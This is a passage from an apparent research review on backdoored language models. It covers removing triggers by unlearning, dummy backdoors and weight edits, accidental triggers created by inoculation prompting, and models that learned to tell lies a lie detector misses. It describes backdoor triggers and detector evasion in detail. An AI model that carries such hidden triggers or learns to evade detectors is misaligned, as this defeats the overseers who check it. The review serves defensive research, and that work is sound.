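In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also stopped the French one, but unlearning "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected it. Fixed-sentence backdoors were the main exception throughout. They almost always kept working after other backdoors were unlearned, although unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. In the Gaperon models, the French and German backdoors came from the original training on general text, and unlearning either one stopped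 the other. Unlearning a lowercase backdoor added later weakened both, so the effect can cross between training stages.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far the activations of each internal component moved during unlearning. Let d_i(c) be the movement of component c when the model unlearns backdoor i, measured on prompts that contain trigger j. They compared this with the movement when the model unlearns backdoor j itself:

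distance = Σ |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|, summed over all components

When the distance was small, unlearning trigger i usually stopped trigger j as well. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

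This fits the shared-machinery argument from the previous section, but it doesn't establish the cause. A model that has stopped switching to French will have activations like those of a model trained to stop, so the small distance could be a result of the success rather than the reason for it. The triggers were also very similar. The researchers acknowledge that the models might partly have learned to ignore any group of three strange words, which would not help against a different kind of trigger.

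#### Planting a dummy backdoor

The "dummy backdoor" method of Iwahana and colleagues addresses that last concern by using different forms of trigger. The defender takes a model that may already have a backdoor and plants another with a known trigger, the word "BadMagic". Like the hidden backdoor, this dummy makes the model comply with harmful requests. The defender then trains the model to refuse those requests when "BadMagic" is present. Each stage uses 200 examples. The table gives the hidden trigger's success rate before and after the procedure.

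| Hidden trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

Training the Llama models to refuse harmful requests, but without the dummy, left success rates of 58%, 88% and 24%. The dummy therefore accounts for most of the improvement, except perhaps with the sentence-structure trigger. The procedure also worked on a model that contained all three hidden backdoors.

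The proposed explanation again involves shared internal changes. For each trigger, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations with and without it. In the middle and later layers, the differences for two triggers of the same form pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1, where 1 means an identical direction. For triggers of different forms, the similarity was still often 0.6 to 0.8. This may be partly because all these triggers produced similar answers.

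The defense mainly failed when the dummy backdoor and the hidden one did different things. For example, a dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted, or plant several dummies, which takes more work. The Mistral models' helpfulness scores also fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10. The researchers did not test the defense against an attacker who knew about it.

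#### Backdoors that change instead of disappearing

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, followed the process in more detail, with 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents that could use e-mail, files and bank accounts. A hidden trigger, such as a particular city in the user's profile, made the agent delete files or transfer money. The defender planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger.

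Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the hidden ones before any unlearning. In the remaining cases, the hidden backdoor survived, weakened, or changed its action, so that the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted behavior. A test that looked only for the original action would miss a backdoor that had changed in this way. Unlearning the second backdoor then made most of the remaining ones ineffective. The hidden trigger's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the agents learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they learned to mention the trigger and refuse the planted action.

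Models with several hidden backdoors were harder to clean. Planting a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the hidden ones. Even when the defender knew one hidden trigger and trained against it directly, 8 of the 60 measurements on the other backdoors remained at 5% or more.

The agents had also learned to announce a trigger before acting, with phrases such as "Magic location detected!", which let Huang and colleagues measure recognition separately from action. Agents trained to refuse announced the defender's trigger every time but almost never performed the planted action. They kept announcing it partly because the refusal examples included the announcement. But in one model trained only to carry on with the task, the researchers found traces of trigger-related words in the middle layers even though its answers had become normal. Training can evidently stop the action but leave some recognition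 in place, which would make it easier for the behavior to return.

These studies disagree about which similarities matter. Iwahana and colleagues found that the two backdoors had to do the same thing, while the form of the trigger mattered little. Huang and colleagues found that the type of trigger mattered more than the type of action, and that a hidden backdoor never survived intact when its trigger was the same type as the defender's. But their triggers of the same type also shared an announcement, which could have produced the effect. Until someone separates these influences, a defender can't tell in advance whether unlearning a chosen trigger will also work on an unknown one.

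### Knowing the trigger helps, but the setting also matters

A defender who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, tried this on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, each with six kinds of backdoor. When the planted behavior was an insult or a needless refusal, the backdoors' success rates fell from nearly 100% to 1% or less. This matches the previous section's arithmetic for a trigger that the training covers.

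The same treatment failed on backdoors that made the model insert a secret key into computer code. These backdoors still worked 84 to 92% of the time, probably because they operated only when the user asked for code, while the training prompts were general requests. The model had learned to ignore the trigger in general requests but still responded to it in coding requests. Knowing the trigger is therefore not enough to remove a backdoor if the defender doesn't know where the trigger works.

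Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE, which edits the weights directly instead of training the model on examples. They find the average difference between a model's activations with and without the trigger and treat it as a direction, b. They then change the weights W that write into each of the middle and later layers:

W* = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The vector u is what remains of b after removing its overlap with four directions involved in refusing harmful requests. After the edit, these weights can no longer write anything along b, but their contribution to refusal stays the same. A further correction deals with drift that builds up from layer to layer.

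NEEDLE reduced the backdoors' average success rate from over 99% to 1.7% in Gemma and 5% in Qwen, including 0% on the code backdoors, and lowered the models' performance by less than 1% on average. In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the full method. NEEDLE was less effective against a backdoor that made Qwen refuse harmless requests, which still worked 12 to 16% of the time because the edit preserves the refusal mechanism that the backdoor uses. NEEDLE also depends on another method to find the trigger.

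### Other inputs may still reach the backdoor

Blocking a known trigger can leave other ways to activate the same behavior. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, showed this in image classifiers, where a small patch or distortion made the model assign any picture to a chosen class. Two published repair methods reduced the original trigger's success rate to roughly chance on a set of simple photographs. The researchers then computed small changes to each picture that moved the classifier's activations in the same direction as the original trigger. These alternative triggers succeeded 74 to 87% of the time after one repair and 63 to 85% after the other. After training the classifiers on the alternative triggers with correct labels, the researchers could still find new ones.

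People can fool most image classifiers with carefully computed changes, whether or not the classifier has a backdoor, so part of this success may come from a general weakness. Abad and colleagues tried to rule that out by steering their search along the backdoor's direction, but that doesn't show how well the same search would work on a classifier that never had a backdoor. Text is also harder to adjust in tiny steps than pixels are.

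There is a hint of the same thing in language models, however. In the dummy-backdoor experiments, one attacker planted a backdoor in a Llama model with a long random string as its trigger, but the backdoor also responded to a word the attacker hadn't chosen. Before the defenders had planted anything, their trigger word, "BadMagic", made the model comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without any trigger.

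This seems to conflict with the finding that unlearning one trigger can stop others, but both results could follow from where training changes the model. A backdoored model has to recognize the trigger and then produce the behavior. If training weakens only its recognition of one trigger, another input can still set off the behavior. Training that changes parts of the model that several triggers share should weaken them all. The test by Abad and colleagues was also harder, because they searched for any trigger that still worked, while Bouger and colleagues checked a fixed list of planted triggers. A repair can easily pass a check of known triggers and still fail a search for new ones.

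### Are planted backdoors a fair test?

Critics of the sleeper-agent work argue that a planted trigger may be unusually hard to train away because the model learns it as an explicit exception. Ordinary training includes no such exception, so its effects tend to generalize. The essay *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the example of a model trained not to produce racist text, which doesn't need separate training for Wednesdays and Thursdays, for English and Spanish, or for lowercase and capital letters. On this view, the 2024 result shows that an exception can survive training that never includes the trigger, but it is weak evidence about bad behavior that a model acquired in some other way.

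A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly thought the results looked "more like normal backdoor research". The important question to the commenter is how a model's tendency to pursue a goal in one scenario changes when it is rewarded for pursuing that goal in another. This effect is close to k from the previous section, and planting a trigger may push k well below its natural value.

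Defenders of the 2024 experiment reply that it involved more than a trigger and a trained response, because some of its models reasoned deceptively in their scratchpads and continued to do so after safety training. Safety training can also fail to carry over to new settings even when nobody has trained the model to make an exception. Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of chat, carried over poorly to its work as an agent.

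Planted backdoors could also be easier to remove than natural flaws. Researchers usually add them in a short burst of training at the end, while a natural tendency may develop over a much longer period and rely on the same internal mechanisms as abilities the developer wants to keep. Earlier work cited in *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that such narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations, which help auditors infer the training's purpose. A flaw that developed more gradually might not leave these traces. The same paper cites evidence that findings from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how the organisms were trained, which agrees with the sleeper-agent replication. It proposes checking that a model organism's activations and written reasoning look natural before drawing conclusions from it.

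The Gaperon models provide a partial check, because their language backdoors were spread through the original training and unlearning still worked on them. But those backdoors were also planted, with explicit triggers, so they address only the worry about late and shallow training. The objections point in opposite directions, and the failures and successes in this section don't directly give a success rate for natural flaws. A better comparison would apply the same treatments to planted backdoors and to triggers that nobody planted, including those that corrective training can create by accident.

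## Can ordinary corrective training create a hidden trigger by accident?

A trigger can form without anyone planting it. If the bad examples in a model's training data share a feature that the good examples lack, the model can learn to misbehave only when that feature is present. Some methods that developers use to correct misbehavior, or to keep a model from learning it, create this contrast in the training data.

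Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Even before any corrective training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

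Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterward, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad answers look acceptable. Their standard test consists of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with 100 sampled answers to each. They then asked the same questions with a cue from the bad data.

### Mixing bad examples with good ones

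In the recipe experiment described earlier, only the fish dishes were poisoned. Besides giving misaligned answers to the bored user on a fishing trip, GPT-4o gave them 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% of the time when the user was planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. It never gave them to the ordinary versions of these questions. None of these users asked for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the problem.

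The good recipes hid the problem less completely in GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. It misbehaved on several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

As in the earlier example of opposing rewards in chats and coding tasks, the model can fit both kinds of recipe only by treating fish differently.

The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers with this instruction.

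| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard test | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Replacing most of the insecure code with good conversations hardly lowered GPT-4o's rate of misalignment under the cue. The standard test detected almost nothing with either mix, so a developer using it would have had no reason to think the mix mattered. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment under the cue. On a few questions, the rate was higher with a middling share of insecure code than with a high one, and this result held up when Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check it.

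More ordinary cues than a Python string can also work. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised the rate too, though by less. In a version with bad security advice instead of insecure code, the researchers used the cue "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner", which real users might well write. The model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern in that version.

### Training on good examples afterward

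The second remedy is the closest of the three to ordinary corrective training. The researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good conversations. After 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when prompts included the coding cue.

This remedy greatly reduced both the triggered and the visible behavior. The model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same cue, so by that rough comparison, the later training removed more than 95% of the triggered misalignment. Three models giving 800 answers each would produce only about ten misaligned answers with the cue and about one without it.

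At a rate of 0.41%, the model would still give about 4,000 bad answers per million requests that contained the cue, and the standard test would miss them. The pattern also appeared with a different set of good conversations, and it persisted in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 of them.

The difference between the two remedies fits the earlier distinction between passive survival and active sharpening, because the bad examples keep rewarding the behavior under the trigger only when good and bad data are mixed. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the amounts of good and bad data also differed.

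Neither experiment involved a red team. The good conversations answered ordinary requests, not ones chosen to make the model fail. Red-teamers look for prompts on which the model misbehaves. Training corrects the model most strongly on these prompts, so training on them might work better than training on the same number of ordinary conversations. The effect might also be narrower, as it was for the Claude models trained on near-copies of the blackmail test.

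### Asking for the bad behavior during training

The third remedy keeps the bad answers and changes the prompts. In one version, users ask for insecure code to use in a class on security. Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this data. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1, trained this way, behaved well on the standard questions, but when they added similar classroom language to the questions, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. With the same language added, models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

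Inoculation prompting is a more systematic version. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) start with data that teaches a useful skill together with a bad habit, such as programming solutions that cheat on the tests. They add a request for the habit to every training prompt, for example "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", and leave it out when the model is in use. The resulting models learned to program but picked up much less of the cheating.

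Tan and colleagues, who named the technique in another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, give a simpler example. They trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model wrote in English but still used capital letters.

There are two main accounts of why this works.

On the first account, the model reinterprets the bad examples. If it already cheats when told to, the instruction accounts for the cheating and training has little left to change, so the model doesn't develop a general habit. Wichers and colleagues favor this explanation. Across their experiments, instructions that produced more bad behavior before training also tended to inoculate better, although the correlation was noisy. A project member commenting on a forum post about *Inoculation prompting* suggested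 a variant in which the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen its tendency to behave badly.

On the second account, the model learns the bad behavior as usual but ties it to the instruction. Taking the instruction away then turns the behavior off but leaves it in the model, so inoculation has created a backdoor with the instruction as its trigger.

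One way to distinguish the accounts is to replace the instruction with an irrelevant sentence. A fact about Venus, for example, can't explain bad medical advice, so it should have no effect if the instruction works only through reinterpretation. The February 2026 post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes such tests in several published set-ups. In some, irrelevant sentences partly or fully suppressed the learned traits, which supports the second account. But in the Spanish and capitals set-up, they made the traits spread more.

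In the same experiments, a single fixed instruction often suppressed the desired trait along with the unwanted one. Using thousands of rewordings instead brought back much of the desired trait, presumably because the model had no fixed phrase to tie it to, but in most set-ups the unwanted trait came back too. Each data point came from a single training run, so the details are uncertain.

Other results favor reinterpretation. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to the prompts had a much smaller effect than real inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and did more than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, but it should have disappeared if the model had simply tied all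 of the bad behavior to that prompt. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the model, the data and the instruction.

### Triggers that inoculation leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the conversation, usually from the developer. Models inoculated this way behaved well without a system prompt, but misbehaved under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not misbehave under these prompts, so the combination of insecure code and inoculation had turned the prompts into triggers.

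Their most striking case mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. All 90 questions included an unusual formatting instruction, which already acted as a trigger. With that instruction present, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt, seven of the ten said they were Hitler in at most 1% of answers. The persona was not suppressed in one other model, which the researchers left out of the later tests. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%.

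Models that had never been inoculated gave their name as Hitler 0% of the time under the same system prompt, so the prompt triggers the persona only because of inoculation.

The evidence for some of the other triggers is weaker. "When roleplaying, be funny!" revived the persona in as many as 90% of one inoculated model's answers and in none of another's. But it also raised the rate in uninoculated models, from 31% to 69%, so its effect may not come from inoculation. With a different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, only close paraphrases revived the persona. The range of prompts that revive the persona evidently depends on how the inoculation prompt is worded, in ways that nobody can yet predict.

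### Looking inside an inoculated model

If a model doesn't show the behavior without the prompt, its outputs alone can't show whether it never learned the behavior or learned to show it only with the prompt. A researcher who posted results in August 2026 therefore examined the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, after training it on bad medical advice. The researcher trained one version without a system prompt, one with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and one with system prompts stating neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all."

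The researcher subtracted the original model's average activations from the misaligned model's to get a direction associated with misalignment. Removing this direction from the misaligned model's activations reduced its misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%. Removing a random direction of the same size reduced them only to 21.1%, so the direction associated with misalignment was involved in the behavior.

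Without their training prompts, the inoculated models were even further from the misaligned model on this measure than a version trained on correct medical advice. Restoring the prompts moved them about halfway back toward the misaligned model, and the evil prompt and the neutral facts gave nearly the same result. This suggests that the models had learned much of what the bad data taught and tied it to the prompt. However, the measure also picks up harmless effects of training on medical questions.

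The model's medical answers showed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1 for resemblance to the bad advice, the version trained with neutral facts scored 0.47 without them and 0.77 with them. The higher score was about the same as that of the model trained without any system prompt. A sentence about mosquitoes contains no request for bad advice, so the model must have learned to connect the two in training.

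For broad misalignment, the researcher added an important control by giving the same prompts to the untrained model.

| System prompt during the test | Inoculated model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| *Trained with the evil prompt* | | |
| No system prompt | 0.0% | – |
| Evil prompt restored | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Prompt with the opposite meaning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Trained with neutral facts* | | |
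| No system prompt | 0.4% | – |
| Neutral fact restored | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Fact with the opposite meaning | 22.9% | 0.0% |

The last column shows that the untrained model misbehaves slightly more often than the trained one under the same prompt, because the prompt contains an instruction to do so. The jump from 0% to 36.8% is therefore no evidence that hidden misalignment has come back, and an attacker gains nothing from this trigger that they couldn't already get from the original model.

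The neutral facts did create a new trigger. The model gave misaligned answers 17 to 24% of the time even after true statements it had never seen in training, about the Sahara, Venus, freezing water and piano keys. An instruction to use complete sentences had no such effect. The trigger may therefore be any plain statement of fact, though one instruction isn't enough to establish that. If so, the trigger would be very common, because developers often put facts such as the date or a product description in system prompts. An inoculation prompt that openly describes the bad behavior may therefore be safer than a meaningless one.

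The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and its results differ from those for GPT-4.1, where innocent prompts revived misalignment after inoculation with the same evil prompt. The control is still useful for judging other studies. Dubiński and colleagues' Python cue passes it because the original model never misbehaved under that cue.

The control also matters for a study of which prompts revive suppressed behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared two predictors. The first was a test prompt's similarity to the inoculation prompt in wording and meaning. The second was how closely the test prompt reproduced the model's average activations on the inoculated training examples, measured just before the model began to answer. For emergent misalignment, the rank correlation with the triggered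 rate was 0.89 for activations and 0.67 for text in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and 0.77 and 0.51 in one with 14 billion. When the suppressed behavior was writing in capital letters, the correlation was about 0.9 for activations, while text similarity did not help predict the rate.

Some of the test prompts, such as "You give bad advice", might also make an untrained model misbehave, which could explain part of the correlation for misalignment. The method also needs the inoculated training data for comparison, so it suits a developer who wants to check a remedy but not an outside tester who has never seen the data.

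Inoculating earlier in training doesn't avoid the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models first learned an invented word for a quarantined setting and were later trained on the bad examples labeled with that word. Every test prompt containing the word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it or replaced it with English synonyms often did too.

### Clean data can teach the trigger

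In the experiments so far, bad data alone made the model misbehave, and the remedy restricted when it did so. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the bad data alone did almost nothing and adding clean data created the trigger.

Their clearest demonstration uses a harmless trait. A model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on only the first 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training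 time wasn't the cause. The effect disappeared when they removed the names from the prompts.

The experiment closest to safety training used examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the stated grading rule without doing the task properly. Each bad example came with an inoculation prompt, and the clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. When all were bad, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were bad, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, the latter about the same as before training.

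The more misaligned model had seen about 190 bad examples, and the less misaligned one had seen 970. The misalignment rates are the highest reached during each run, so the final rates may be lower. Even so, a developer who tested the bad data by itself could have judged it nearly harmless.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the bad data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. It tends to attribute the trait to the task, because that requires a smaller change. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger as the explanation. In their model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present in an ordinary conversation is

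L = 1 / (1 + v/n + v/(u + q·m))

where n is the number of bad examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The constants u and v represent training's resistance to blaming the task and the trigger, and v is much larger.

With the researchers' illustrative values of u = 50 and v = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 bad examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, L stays at 0.03 however many are added.

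The experiments broadly agree. With math problems as the clean data, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 6.0%, no higher than with bad data alone, and with general instructions it was 9.7%. But in another model, 50,000 bad examples were enough to teach German without any clean data, which the regression doesn't predict.

This complicates the usual advice to add good examples that closely resemble the bad ones. Such examples best teach the model what it shouldn't do in general, but they also show it most clearly what sets the bad ones apart. The effect should be much weaker if developers can make the two kinds look alike, for instance by removing templates or tags that identify an example's source.

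### Narrowing a trigger on purpose

Developers can also use this kind of contrast deliberately. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) assume that most training examples show a desired and an undesired trait together, and that the developer can identify a few clean ones. Their method, stratified inoculation, keeps the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples. The clean examples get a variety of ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the undesired trait. They are 5% of the data, but they appear often enough to make up a quarter of training.

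They tested this on six combinations of models and traits. In every case, the undesired trait appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it than with standard inoculation. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three set-ups with harmful advice, and the models kept more of the desired trait on average. Mislabeling bad examples as clean made the undesired trait appear more often when prompts didn't ask for it, but mislabeling clean examples as bad did little harm.

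The behavior was still available to anyone who used the inoculation prompt. The researchers tried two ways to restrict this:

- They replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The undesired trait became weaker roughly in proportion, so about half of it remained.
- They added a password to the inoculation prompt on the bad examples and gave clean answers when the password was wrong or missing. The trait then appeared mainly when both the prompt and the correct password were present. A developer could delete the password from users' messages before they reached the model.

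This is narrowing rather than removal under this report's definitions. It may still be an improvement, because a developer who chose the trigger knows what to block. But Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested a fixed set of prompts and didn't search for others that might trigger the behavior, so they can't say how many unintended triggers remained.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a small set of added weights instead of a text prompt. They train these weights to produce the undesired trait, keep them attached and fixed while the model learns its task, and then discard them. Prompts that resembled or negated an inoculation prompt revived the trait less often and less strongly than after ordinary inoculation. A variant that preserved more of the desired trait also left more of these triggers.

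### What weakens an accidental trigger

Most of the inoculation experiments trained a model on answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and often writes out its reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences with supervised training on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt told the model to get trivia wrong and handle everything else truthfully. Before training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers under this prompt, so the comparison passes the control described above.

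Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% after training on its own. After training on its own answers, prompts that were merely similar to the inoculation prompt or had the opposite meaning no longer worked as triggers. The benefit of using a model's own answers was large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but absent for Qwen3-32B. The experiment only approximates on-policy training, since GPT-4.1 wrote all its answers before training rather than during it.

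Including reasoning in the training answers also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's triggered rate was 18.4% after training on plain answers from Qwen3-32B and 3.1% after training on answers that included Qwen's reasoning. The reasoning may act as extra inoculation, because it includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer. But most of the improvement must come from differences in the answers or their format, because the rate was already down to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers that followed it. The reasoning text itself accounts for the further drop to 3.1%.

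If the developer knows the trigger, a small amount of targeted training can do more. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) took 200 answers that an inoculated model had given without its inoculation prompt. They then added the prompt to the same questions and trained the model to give the same answers. In three models trained on dangerous sports advice, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 29–40% to nearly zero. Training on 200 general instructions reduced it only partly, so the match with the trigger mattered.

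The repair also worked against most paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt, with at most 3% misalignment for the sports models. For models trained on bad medical or financial advice, a generic "malicious, evil" prompt still caused some misalignment. Part of this may be unrelated to the training, given how the untrained Qwen model responded to such a prompt.

A red team that found an accidental trigger could repair it in much the same way, but finding it would be harder than in these studies. The researchers used deliberately bad data and knew what was in it, so they could choose cues to match. They also didn't search for failures, penalize the ones they found and search again, as red-teamers do. A direct test would give a red team a model trained on bad data that the team had never seen and let it correct every failure it could find. Comparing how often cues from that data triggered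 the bad behavior before and after the corrections would show whether red-teaming had removed the trigger, left it alone or made it sharper.

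## When does training against a detector produce honesty, and when evasion?

People can't read every answer a model gives during training, so developers use detectors to decide which answers to penalize. A model can avoid a lie detector's penalty by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied which of these behaviors models learn. The outcome depended on the training method, the share of lies the detector caught, and how far training let the model move from an honest starting point.

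### The lie-detector experiment

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's internal log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive answer denies it.

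The detector was a simple statistical formula that estimated the probability of a lie from activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, kept another 5% for the final test and used the detector to help label the rest. The labels simulate a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers miss lies and prefer the deceptive answers, while expensive reviewers recognize lies but see only the answers the detector flags. An undetected lie therefore earns a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

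A standard formula turns these rewards into choices between two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

An undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time. The formula gives about 12% for a detected lie, although the paper states 5%. The incentive to lie never disappears, because a model that told only undetected lies would earn the highest possible reward.

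Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods on the same labels. The off-policy method, DPO, trains the model directly on the pairs in the dataset, never on its own answers. In the on-policy method, GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model trained on the labels scored them. The detector only labeled the data, and it always read the original model's activations, so a model could evade it only through the text of its answers.

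GPT-4o judged whether the finished models' answers were lies, and it agreed with human judges 91% of the time. Three of the models gave these results on 100 test prompts:

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, though the paper elsewhere puts the turning point nearer 70% or even 60%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Llama gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions before any of this training, often because the background facts included an instruction to lie or because the lie was trivial. The DPO result is therefore evidence that training didn't make the model more deceptive, but weaker evidence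 that it made the model honest.

### Why catching most lies was not enough

Let q be the detector's true positive rate. A lie chosen at random earns −1 with probability q and 2 with probability 1 − q, so its average reward is

−q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q

Telling the truth gets a reward of 1, so lying at random has a higher average reward only when q is below one third. At q = 0.7, lying at random gets −0.1 on average. Yet GRPO models trained against detectors with q near 0.7 lied in most of their answers.

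They could do so because their lies were not a random sample. If the detector catches a share r of the lies a model has learned to tell, those lies earn 2 − 3r on average. That is more than the truth earns whenever r is below one third, even if the detector caught most lies in the original data. GRPO compares eight attempts at the same question, so it can single out the kind of lie that scores well. DPO has only one fixed pair of answers per question and cannot try variations. The DPO models seem to have learned roughly how often the labels favored lies overall, but not which lies the detector missed.

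The original q, the share of lies the detector catches, still matters because the reward model has to learn from the undetected lies in the data. About 17,600 of the 58,500 labeled pairs contain one when q is 0.7, but only about 2,900 do when q is 0.95. With so few examples, the reward model can't easily learn to distinguish undetected lies, and it gives nearly all lies low scores. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact rewards, it exploited the labels better, and the detector had to catch more lies to keep the trained model honest.

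That reward model recognized about 35% of undetected lies when q was 0.88 and about 55% when q was 0.7. Over the same range, the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%, and the researchers doubt that better recognition alone explains such a large increase. It may be partly because training amplifies small differences. Once one kind of lie scores slightly above the truth, every further update makes it more common.

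Most of the deceptive GRPO model's lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, much as athletes who microdose take amounts too small for a test to flag. A stricter threshold would have caught many of these lies but also flagged more truthful answers. In a cheaper version of the experiment, flagged answers got the low reward without human review, so some truthful answers did too. Preliminary results suggested that deception in this version fell as the true positive rate approached 90%, then rose again as false alarms became common.

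The same formula shows why developers might use a detector this way despite the risk. Suppose that 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and a company can afford 18,000 expensive reviews. Random checks would catch 15% of the lies, and the average reward for lying would be 1.55. If a rough detector trained on only 300 examples selected the answers to review, the same number of reviews could catch 80% of the lies. The average reward for lying would then fall to −0.4, if the model didn't adapt.

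### Staying close to an honest starting model

GRPO usually includes a penalty for changing the model too much. Training maximizes

reward − β × D

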